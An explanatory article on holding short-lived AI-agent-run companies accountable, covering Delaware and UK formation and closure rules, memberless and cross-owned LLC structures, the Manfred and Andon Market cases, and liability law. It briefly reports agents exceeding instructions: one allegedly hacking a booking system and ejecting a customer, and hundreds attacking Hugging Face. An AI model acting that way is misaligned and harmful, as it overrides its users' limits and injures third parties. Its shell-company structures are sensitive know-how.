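# Accountability for short-lived companies run by AI agents

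## Companies, limited liability and how short a company's life can be

In an AI-run company, AI agents make the ordinary decisions, whoever owns the company. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as filing forms or paying bills, without a human approving each one. Since May 2026, American firms have offered services that let an agent register a company and open its bank account. The same agent could file the papers to close the company a few weeks later. Because a lawsuit takes months or years, by the time people the company harmed reach a court, there may be no company left to sue and no money to collect.

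Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how to hold these companies accountable. Some think existing law can already hold the people behind such a company accountable. Others want a separate legal form for AI-run companies, a named human who answers for each company, or a register of the agents. All of them argue from the ordinary rules of company law, which are far older than AI and allowed very short-lived companies before any software could run one.

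### Legal entities and limited liability

A legal entity is an organization the law treats as a person, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib describe the corporation as a response to businesses that had grown too sprawling for the law to identify who was responsible. It gave claimants "a registered name with identifiable assets" to pursue.

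In a corporation, shareholders own the business and elect directors to oversee it. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a more flexible American form. Its owners, called members, run it themselves or appoint managers, and a private agreement sets most of its other rules. The British private limited company resembles a corporation because it has shareholders and directors.

Limited liability is the rule that owners can lose what they put into a company but do not owe its debts. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the debts of an LLC belong to the LLC, and nobody owes them "solely by reason of being a member or acting as a manager". Because of the word "solely", a member who personally cheats a customer can still owe that customer money. Much of the dispute about AI-run companies concerns how far this personal liability extends when software did the cheating.

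The rule exists because few people would put savings into a business they do not run if its failure could cost them their house. The British registrar, Companies House, lists limited liability among the benefits of registering, along with easier credit and more flexibility in raising capital. When a company cannot pay its debts, its creditors bear the loss. A bank can protect itself by refusing to lend until an owner signs a personal guarantee, which the Delaware statute permits, but a pedestrian hit by the company's van had no chance to bargain. The statute also allows a company to start with no money, since even a sole member may join without contributing anything. Such a company can be judgment-proof from its first day, meaning it has too few assets to pay what a court awards.

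A registered agent is the person or firm a company must name to receive legal papers. The term is unrelated to AI agents. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if its papers name someone else. A nominee agrees to be named as owner or director while someone else makes the decisions. A shell company has no real business or staff, and people often use one to hold money or hide its owner. None of these arrangements is unlawful in itself.

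### From filing to cancellation

A large share of American companies register in Delaware, where forming an LLC takes one short document, the certificate of formation. Under the Delaware Code, the certificate must contain the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent, but it does not have to name an owner. Someone who signs it on another's behalf does not have to show proof of authority. The LLC keeps the list of members and managers itself. It must give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of one human contact, who may be an employee or a designated agent with no stake in the business.

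The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Fee Schedule* (2026), revised on August 1, sets the fee for forming an LLC at $110. Processing within 24 hours costs another $50, and processing within one hour costs another $1,000. The Division accepts filings for the one-hour service until 9 p.m.

The company next needs a federal tax number and a bank account. Meow, an American firm that sells banking to businesses run with AI agents, treats the tax number as a prerequisite for an account, and its *The One-Prompt Business* puts the wait at one to two weeks through the usual formation services. Stripe, one of these services, charges $500 for a Delaware corporation with next-day filing, the tax number and a registered agent for the first year, according to its *Incorporate your startup*. On May 28, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that Meow's customers could have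 an AI agent form the entity and open the account in the same conversation. Meow is describing its own product here, but none of the steps is unusual.

A company can start trading at once. Carey reports in *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* that 20% of the startups formed through Stripe's service have a paying customer within 30 days. Early customers are therefore not unusual, and a rule that treated such speed as a sign of fraud would catch many honest founders.

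Closing an LLC takes three steps. Dissolution is the decision to stop. Members holding more than two-thirds of the profits can vote for it, or the company's agreement can set a date from the start. Winding up follows, in which whoever is in charge collects what the company is owed, pays creditors and gives members anything left. Cancellation is the filing that ends the legal entity. It costs $220 plus the annual tax. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 400* (2026) raised that tax from $300 to $400, and the higher rate applies from the 2026 tax year, according to Capitol Services' *Delaware Fee and Annual Tax Changes* (2026). Forming and closing an LLC at ordinary speed costs $730 in total state charges.

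The Delaware Code requires a dissolved LLC to pay creditors before members and to set money aside for claims it has reason to expect within ten years. But the dissolution rules contain no waiting period and no duty to notify creditors, and the certificate of cancellation needs little beyond the company's name and date of formation. The filing office doesn't ask for proof that the company paid or provided for its creditors. The person who signs the certificate does so under penalty of perjury, but that deters only signers who can be found.

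Britain's rules slow down voluntary closure. According to Companies House's *Striking off or dissolving a limited company* (2025), a company cannot apply to close if it has traded in the previous three months. It must send a copy of the application to its creditors, including personal injury claimants, within seven days. The registrar then publishes a notice and waits at least two months, during which anyone with an interest can object. Hiding the application from creditors can bring up to seven years in prison. New directors have also had to verify their identity since November 18, 2025, according to *Companies House doubles filing fee for incorporation*.

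| | Delaware LLC | UK private limited company |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | $110; $1,000 more for one-hour service | £100 online; £156 for same-day service |
| Yearly charge | $400 tax | £50 for the online confirmation statement |
| Wait before applying to close | No fixed period | Three months without trading |
| Notice to creditors | None in the dissolution rules | Copy of the application within seven days |
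| Closing fee | $220 plus the annual tax | £13 online |
| Wait after applying | None; $200 more for same-day service | At least two months from public notice |

The British figures are the fees Companies House has charged since February 1, 2026. A British company that traded for three weeks would need close to six months to close by this route. The delay gives creditors time to object, but the company's bank account freezes only on the day of dissolution, and a dishonest owner can empty it long before then.

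### The 21-day company

In an invented example, an AI agent forms a Delaware LLC on day 1. The company sells portable battery packs online at $150 each and takes 400 orders, worth $60,000 in total. It pays $55,000 to a second company, listed in its records as a supplier. On day 21 the agent files to cancel the LLC. From day 30 buyers complain that their packs are faulty or never came. One pack has caught fire and injured a bystander who bought nothing and whose losses come to $200,000.

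The timetable is feasible in Delaware even with slow paperwork. If the tax number takes two weeks, a week remains for sales.

After the payment to the second company and $730 in state charges, the LLC has at most $4,270. If every buyer wants a refund, the claims against it total $260,000. Under Delaware law, creditors with claims of equal rank share the available money in proportion to their claims, so the bystander would get about $3,285 and each buyer about $2.46. If a court then recovered the whole $55,000 payment, the bystander's share would rise to about $45,600 and each buyer's to about $34, but more than three-quarters of the total claims would remain unpaid.

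If there had been no fire, recovering the $55,000 would have repaid the buyers almost in full, because their money still exists somewhere. But the bystander lost more than the company ever took in, so only a person, a parent company or an insurer with other money can fully compensate the bystander.

Both must answer the same four questions before anyone pays them:

1. **Who was behind it?** The certificate need not name an owner, and the company's own list of members may name a nominee, or may have vanished along with the company. "Whether ownership registers find the person in control" takes this up.
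2. **Where did the money go?** The second company may be a real supplier or the same owner's other pocket. "When courts make owners pay a company's debts" deals with the rules for telling the two apart and for reaching the owner.
3. **Can anyone still sue the company?** A Delaware LLC stops being a separate legal entity when its certificate is cancelled, although the state's Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver to act in its place. "Whether closing a company defeats claims against it" sets out how much that helps.
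4. **In which court?** The buyers may live in thirty states, the company existed only in Delaware's files, and whoever started the agent may live abroad. The same section covers this, since a claimant who needs a receiver has to go to Delaware to get one.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would first ask which AI agent did it. They expect billions of agents "merging, splitting, and dissolving at machine speed", and they argue that courts cannot settle who pays until they can tell one agent from another. Identifying the agent is easy in the case of the 21-day company, because everything the agent did went through one LLC with one name. If the agent had traded without a company, the buyers would have had no name to put on a complaint.

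### What AI adds to an old abuse

Dishonest people used throwaway companies long before AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) gave an early description of an AI version in *Human Indignity*, a paper mostly about the effects of AI personhood on human dignity. He pointed out that corporations can create other corporations, so one controlled by an algorithm could set up a "suicidal corporation" to carry out a single goal, legal or illegal, and then cease to exist, leaving the originator free of any responsibility. He gave the idea one sentence and did not examine the law on closed companies. His claim overstates the protection that law gives, because in Delaware a member who knowingly takes money that should have gone to creditors can have to return it for three years afterwards. But if nobody can find the member, the originator may well escape responsibility in practice.

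The cost per company has fallen since then, but the saving is in labour rather than fees. Yampolskiy quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who wrote that some jurisdictions would form an entity within an hour for as little as $70. Delaware charges more, and its annual tax rose this year. The human work of choosing a form, filling it in and following up with a bank has nearly disappeared. Crawford (2026), also writing for Meow, says in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* that formation takes fifteen minutes. In July the formation service doola (2026) announced that it handles incorporation for a rival product that works from a single prompt.

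Cheap labour makes it practical to run many companies at once. Crawford recommends that a business form a separate LLC for every AI agent it runs, which he calls "operationally insane" under the old paperwork. Someone with worse motives could run a hundred copies of the 21-day company, pay $73,000 in state charges and take in $6 million. As LoPucki recognised, a court order against one copy has no effect on the others. State fees still limit the scheme, because a company that expects to take in less than $730 is not worth forming in Delaware.

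There may also be no human who decided on the harmful act or knew of it. JBizNews reports that on May 1 a project called ClawBank announced that its AI agent Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio without any direct instruction. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* traces the claim to Justice Conder, the project's developer, who has an obvious interest in it. Even if the claim is true, a person built Manfred and gave it the means to file. In Crawford's account of Meow's service, the agent walks a human operator through the steps, so a person is involved at least at the start.

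That person may still know very little. LoPucki describes an initiator who sets a general goal, such as maximizing financial return, and leaves the method to the algorithm. Someone behind an ordinary throwaway company planned to take the money and close, and a court can look for evidence of that plan. But in the 21-day company, the only human instruction on record might be to sell batteries at a profit.

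## How an AI agent can come to run a company today

American LLC statutes leave most of a company's internal management to a private contract, the operating agreement. In 2014, Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first proposed a way to write that contract so that software makes every decision and no human remains in the company. He defends the idea in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). The AI agents that formed or ran businesses in 2026 used simpler methods, and in nearly every account a person or a human-run company was also involved.

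### An LLC with no members

The first technique has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the system runs on and the rights to the software.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

From then on the software can sign contracts and buy property in the LLC's name, because the operating agreement treats the software's output as the company's own acts. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. The software can be as simple as a fixed set of rules for reselling cloud storage. The LLC does need a way to answer lawsuits, since an American court can enter a default judgment against a defendant that ignores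 one. Bayern suggests that the founder keep a lawyer on retainer with power only to defend the company. Regulators can still act against the LLC, and the state can still dissolve it.

The main dispute is over step 4, which depends on how each state treats an LLC that has lost its last member. Many states base their statutes on a model text, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Bayern relies on that act and on several state laws.

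| Provision, as of 2019 | Rule | Use in the techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act, § 110(a)(3) | The operating agreement governs the company's activities | Lets the agreement defer to software |
| Uniform act, § 112(a) | The agreement can make its own amendment depend on an outsider's approval or on some condition | Protects the software's role from later changes |
| Uniform act, § 701(a)(3) | The LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, unless the agreement sets another rule | Allows a period without members, which the agreement can extend |
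| New York LLC Law, § 701(a)(4) | The period is 180 days, or whatever the agreement provides | Allows the same, with a longer default |
| Virginia Code, § 13.1-1038.1 | An LLC can begin with no members, and no default deadline applies after the last one leaves | Counters the claim that every LLC must have a member |
| Delaware Code, title 6, § 18-1101(b) | State policy gives "maximum effect" to freedom of contract in LLC agreements | Supports unusual ownership structures |

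A company that lives for three weeks barely needs the special drafting. In a state that follows the uniform act, the founder of the 21-day company could withdraw on day 2. When the agent filed to cancel on day 21, the 90-day limit would still be more than two months off. (Delaware, where the example is set, has a statute of its own.)

The founder could also keep receiving the company's profits. Bayern notes that a memberless LLC could pay people who have an economic interest in it but no vote, and North Carolina's statute distinguishes a member from an "economic interest owner". A claimant who found that the company had no members would therefore still have reason to ask who was receiving its profits.

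### Two LLCs that own each other

If a state insists that an LLC always have a member, the member can be another company. Bayern's second technique runs as follows:

1. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each.
2. Each LLC adopts an operating agreement that defers to software.
3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
4. The founder withdraws from both.

Each LLC is now the other's only member. Corporate law restricts such circular ownership. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a company's shares cannot be voted while the company or a subsidiary it controls holds them, because directors could otherwise use those votes to stay in office. Typical LLC statutes contain no such ban. Neither LLC has to vote, since the operating agreements already specify who makes decisions. The founder can also form the two LLCs in different states, which may make it harder for a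 claimant to obtain documents from both or sue both in one court.

Suppose the 21-day company were A and its supplier were B. A buyer who asked who owned either company would get the name of the other. But once A's cancellation took effect, B, which holds the $55,000, would have no member. Whether B survived would then depend on the same disputed rules about memberless companies that the second technique was meant to avoid.

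### Objections to a company without owners

Lynn LoPucki responded to these ideas with alarm about what such companies might do (see "The view that every company needs a human who answers for it"). Matthew Scherer doubted that they could lawfully exist. According to Bayern, Scherer argued in a series of blog essays and a 2019 law review article that an LLC has members by definition. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so an LLC that loses its last member would stop being an LLC.

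Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the state's dissolution section lets an LLC survive for a time without members. The uniform act and Virginia's statute even let an LLC start with none. The drafters of the uniform act had in mind "shelf" companies, which are formed in advance and left unused until needed. Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from one that does business on its own. These provisions defeat the argument from the definition, but they are weak evidence that any legislature meant to permit a permanent business with no owners.

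Scherer also argued that a memberless LLC must dissolve, whatever its operating agreement provides. The uniform act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change, and Bayern points out that the 90-day rule is not among them. Even a dissolved LLC continues to exist until it is wound up, which can take years, and whoever winds it up need not be a member. Bayern infers that software could run a dissolved company too. The software's role would be limited, though, because a company that is winding up should not take new orders for battery packs.

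German law is less permissive toward such a company. A German limited company needs a member when it forms but can lose its last one, for example when the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Bayern and colleagues report that most German scholars accept a company without members only for a transitional period before it dissolves. Some of the scholars who object to a permanently memberless company argue that it has no body able to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues think this objection is much weaker once software can make those decisions.

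Lauren Scholz has argued that an agreement that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary.

The broadest objection is that judges would find the arrangement absurd. Bayern thinks they would encounter it only after the LLC had done business, when it would be harder to reject. He imagines a robot that uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the owner and sue. They have suffered no obvious legal wrong, and a court that dissolved the LLC would have to decide what happened to the house and the purchase money. He adds that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole, and it is now routine. Only one state would need to allow the arrangement, because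 American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

The house is a convenient example because nobody is harmed. In the 21-day company, a bystander has lost $200,000, and a judge who finds that the LLC has no member has good reason to examine how it was set up. Bayern would have the law respond to the abuse but leave the company's formal status alone. He sets aside whether fraud, which requires human intent, becomes too hard to police when software runs companies. For buyers who paid $150 for a battery pack that never came, that question matters far more than whether the LLC had a member.

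### An owner who stays and does nothing

A founder can avoid most of this dispute by skipping step 4, remaining the only member and leaving the decisions to software. Bayern considers the software's control fragile under this arrangement, because a sole member can by default rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits. This fragility is an advantage for an injured customer, because a human still has the power to stop the agent.

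An operating agreement can also leave a company with human members who have no power over it. In Bayern's extreme version, a founder recruits 1,000 members almost at random, pays each a token sum, and requires 990 of them to agree to any new decision. Twenty members accept a second payment to vote no every time. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the software's instructions never change. Four like-minded people could do much the same by requiring unanimous consent. A claimant who tracked down one of the 1,000 would find an owner who had no control over the company and probably knew nothing about it.

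A promoter willing to lie can use a simpler method. Operating agreements are private, and Bayern observes that a promoter could give a false name as the member. In Delaware, that name would appear only in the company's own records.

Commercial services involve a person at the start, but that person may have very little to do. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, the "only human-touch step" in forming a Delaware company is an identity check, for which the founder gives a social security number, a driver's license and a selfie to Plaid, the firm that handles the check. Anthropic's AI model Claude does the rest. If the agent behind the 21-day company opened its account this way, somebody has a verified human name on record, though it may be a nominee's.

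### Company statutes written for software

Some legislatures have deliberately allowed software to help run companies. Bayern notes that Vermont created a type of LLC in 2018 that may provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". Wyoming in 2021, and Tennessee and the Marshall Islands in 2022, passed statutes for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are groups that hold funds and vote through blockchain software. All three let a DAO register as a kind of LLC and leave some of its management to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Registration gives the members limited liability. The section "What the DAO cases decided about organizations with no legal form" covers what can happen to members of a DAO that never registers.

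These statutes only partly fit AI agents. A smart contract carries out rules that its programmers fixed in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses its own next step, so a legislature that approved the use of smart contracts did not clearly approve the use of AI agents.

A DAO registered as an LLC can probably form another company, because it is a legal entity and American law has long allowed one entity to own or manage another. The same rule makes the cross-ownership technique possible, and it means the chain of companies that Yampolskiy imagined needs no special statute. In practice, each company in the chain would have to name a person, because the federal application for a tax number requires a human "responsible party", according to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026). All of the companies could name the same person.

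Vendors already advertise DAO companies for agents. One tool on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for AI agents, is advertised as giving each agent a Wyoming DAO LLC with a tax number and an insured bank account, after a human sponsor passes a one-time identity check. The listing carries a warning about "suspicious patterns". ClawHub's *Autobahn* is supposed to let agents form, finance and even litigate for such entities. These listings are not evidence that any agent has obtained a company this way.

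Delaware may go further with a draft bill for a separate type of AI company, discussed in "The view that AI-run companies need their own supervised legal form". Nay, the founder of the firm Norm Ai, argued in a 2023 essay that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, recall that essay in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026).

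### Manfred and Aineko LLC

ClawBank's agent Manfred is the best-known case of an AI forming a company, though accounts conflict on what the humans did. Manfred registered Aineko LLC in Ohio, and reportedly also completed the federal tax-number application online, opened an insured bank account and created a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Claw Times, the developer, Justice Conder, told the news site CoinDesk that to the company's knowledge no agent had "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation before.

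According to BlockEden.xyz, no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers into the tax agency's website, but Claw Times reports that a human has to co-sign the initial filing. According to Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a personal blog post, Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor and would answer for its broken contracts and any harm it caused, though the post cites no signed document.

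These versions overlap, since a developer can leave every form to an agent and still sign a guarantee. The claim that no human appears anywhere is the hardest to accept, because BlockEden.xyz itself says the tax application needs a human responsible party. The Ohio filing and the tax application would show who is named.

If Conder did sign a guarantee, it may cover less than Rentier Digital suggests. A guarantor normally owes only the debts that the guarantee describes. A bank that held Conder's guarantee could collect from him, but a stranger injured by something Aineko sold would usually need another legal ground to claim against him. A guarantor of this kind might not help the bystander in the 21-day company.

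JBizNews reports that with the May 1 announcement, ClawBank also opened company registration to other agents using its system. Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* describes this as a product that includes the tax number and has an agent running the company from its first day.

### Andon Market

Running a company tests an agent for longer than forming one does. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

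Thirteen days after opening, Andon Market published *On Running a Real Business*, its own account of the shop, written in Luna's voice. The post lists decisions from one week that no human approved beforehand: orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell local art on consignment, and changes to staff schedules. Luna had access to the bank account, sales data, email and a phone system. A human "Board" handled broken tools, strategic uncertainties and some physical tasks. The post is promotional, and it responded to online skeptics who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's by giving examples instead.

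Outside reporters saw more human involvement. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate writer who complained that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He also called Luna a "decent manager".

The best-documented decision is a dismissal in August. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan, staff at Andon Labs stepped in, told Luna to search its memory for the policy, and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna may well order greeting cards alone, but the human involvement in this decision is hard to reconcile with co-founder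 Lukas Petersson's description in June of the lab's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers.

Petersson was speaking to Fortune. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, also reports that Andon Labs itself employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. An unpaid clerk or landlord would have a claim against a company with human founders. The experiment also depends on the lab's money. According to the SFGate report, the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

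Other owners may not copy these protections. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent that it says can run any company "fully autonomously", with access to email, phone and banking. Slashdot reports that Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. A customer could connect it to a one-member LLC with no assets or employees, which would be close to the 21-day company.

None of these ventures would force a court to rule on Bayern's techniques, because each has a human member or a human-run parent and so doesn't raise the question of what happens when a company has neither. In his 2019 essay, Bayern cites no ruling on a memberless company run by software. Rentier Digital expects the first serious lawsuit over an agent-run LLC in 2028 or 2029, and expects the outcome to depend on whether the developer is personally liable.

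## The view that existing law already reaches the people behind the company

Existing law may be enough to decide the first lawsuit over an AI-run company. On this view, software is a tool, so whoever built an AI agent, deployed it or profited from it is liable for the harm under the ordinary law of negligence, product liability and fraud. Limited liability does not prevent this, because it does not protect owners from liability for their own wrongs. If this view is right, courts do not need a special type of company or a register of agents.

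The view has support in both American parties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same month, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called for enforcing existing law against AI companies, according to *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (Common Dreams, 2026).

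### Tools and the people who use them

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made this argument at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him promising to resist the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and saying that "the man who wielded the hammer" should bear the consequences. Ferguson said that AI companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but that the audit trails showed people had instructed them.

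He also said that this was not the time for new laws, though that time might come if product liability and consumer protection proved insufficient. The FTC has opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. But in Senate testimony in April, Ferguson said the agency had no role as a general AI regulator unless Congress created one, according to Kelley Drye's summary, *FTC Oversight Hearing*.

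The hammer comparison fits a user who tells an agent to break into a website, but it fits the 21-day company less well because the founder asked only for battery sales at a profit. Two years ago, Ferguson himself objected when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, for what its customers might do with it. His principle is much less clear about people who sell the tool or give a harmless order than about people who give a harmful order.

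In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues against treating AI systems as legal persons. States recognise non-human persons either because doing so is useful, as with corporations, or because the entity matters morally. He thinks neither reason is yet strong enough for AI. Commerce does not require AI personhood, since American statutes already validate contracts made by software, and the law treats an algorithm's error as its user's, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

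Personhood could also make victims worse off. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman points out that if a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell the victim to collect from the car, which owns nothing.

An LLC that owns nothing already gives its owner much of that protection, and an agent can run it without being a legal person. Chesterman distinguishes companies from AI systems because people ultimately stand behind a company's decisions, but that is hard to show when an agent makes the decisions and the public filings name no owner. He also wants traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security to cover possible harm. Delaware requires none of these from someone who forms an LLC, so his proposals go beyond enforcing existing law.

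### Claims against a person

A claimant can sue a founder directly, without asking a court to set limited liability aside (a separate route covered in "When courts make owners pay a company's debts"). The broadest direct claim is negligence. California's general rule, quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The injured bystander could argue that a careful founder would have checked whether anyone had tested the battery packs. The buyers would find negligence harder to use, because American courts generally refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

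People who take part in a wrong are personally liable for it, even when they act for a company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI names chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports the state's claim that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. In the 21-day company, a founder who approved false listings would have taken part in the wrong. If the agent wrote every listing and the founder read none of them, the claimant would have to rely on negligence.

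Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The doctrine seems to suit AI agents, but the Restatement, the standard American summary of agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts for another. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that AI agents are fundamentally software. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent rather than apply it directly to software. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a founder whose unsupervised agents do market research, build a prototype and write sales forecasts that may be fraudulent. He treats holding that founder vicariously liable as an unsolved challenge.

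A court could avoid the problem by treating the software's acts as its user's own. In a case that Desai and Riedl mention, Air Canada was held liable for bad advice from its customer-service chatbot. But this approach would do little against the founder of the 21-day company. The battery business belonged to the LLC, so the LLC was the software's user, just as it would have been the employer of a human sales clerk.

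Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. The bystander can sue the maker of the battery pack under it, regardless of what software ran the shop, if the maker can be found. A claim against the maker of the AI model is more speculative. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case that followed a minor's suicide. The court let a product claim against the chatbot's developer proceed because the claim concerned the app's design, not the ideas the app expressed. A battery fire is a less direct result of a model's design than what a chatbot says.

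The buyers have better claims under fraud and consumer law. Fraud requires proof that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and the founder may have known nothing. But a company can violate the federal ban on deceptive business practices without intending to deceive. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $150, so the claim for all 400 buyers would probably have to come from a public agency or a class action. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general".

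Intent matters more in hacking law. The main federal statute applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in the autumn that the statute extends poorly to autonomous agents. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston said more broadly in Stanciuc's report that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

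### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The statute removes a defence but creates no new claim. The bystander would still have to prove that the founder was careless and that the carelessness led to the fire. The statute also lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The founder therefore could not argue that the agent decided by itself to take orders it could not fill, but could argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent to do that. Both arguments rest on the same facts, so how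 much AB 316 changes will depend on where judges draw the line between them.

The second defence should weaken over time. After the well-publicised hacking incidents of summer 2026, a founder can hardly claim not to have heard that agents exceed their instructions. But defence lawyers will point out that foreseeing that an agent might misbehave somehow is different from foreseeing that it would sell untested batteries.

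### Fault, and who along the chain bears it

Supporters of liability disagree about whether a company that took care should still pay for harm, as it would under strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group on AI risk, argues that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, belongs in the same legal category as blasting and storing explosives. These activities are so dangerous that the law has long made those who carry them out pay for harm even if they were careful. The institute adds that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design and training.

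Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for each are still forming. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks the problem of proof is manageable. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court can infer fault without examining the software. The inference would be harder for an online shop, since careful businesses also sometimes sell a faulty battery.

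Several companies may have contributed to a single harm. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him a place in a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer. The user's request was innocent, but one firm may have customized and deployed the agent, another may have hosted it, and a third trained the model. Lior would usually put primary responsibility on the leading AI laboratories and some on hosts and deployers whose choices contributed. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would count everyone from designer to deployer as part of a "value chain", except those too remote from the harm. The institute also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms.

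Members of Congress have proposed three ways to divide liability. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, and National Law Review describes how the bill would treat deployers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act covers hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes that bill's separate tests for operators and developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

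| Proposal | Who would owe | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers for misuse or unauthorized changes | A defect, a missing warning or a broken warranty |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators of agents that hack | The operator knew the agent would recklessly cause damage |
| | Developers of agents that hack | No reasonable safeguards, and the developer knew or should have known the agent could hack |
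| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. That might suit the bystander, who would rather sue a large AI company than an unknown founder. But the bystander would still have to connect the fire to a defect in the model. The hacking bill would not apply to a battery fire.

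### A defendant everyone can find

California's suit against OpenAI shows how far existing law can reach when the responsible company is known and has money. The state sued on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition statute and its public nuisance law, both much older than AI agents. It describes a two-and-a-half-day attack by hundreds of agents and calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. On this account, the wrong was OpenAI's decision to run the test that way, so nobody has to decide what the agents intended.

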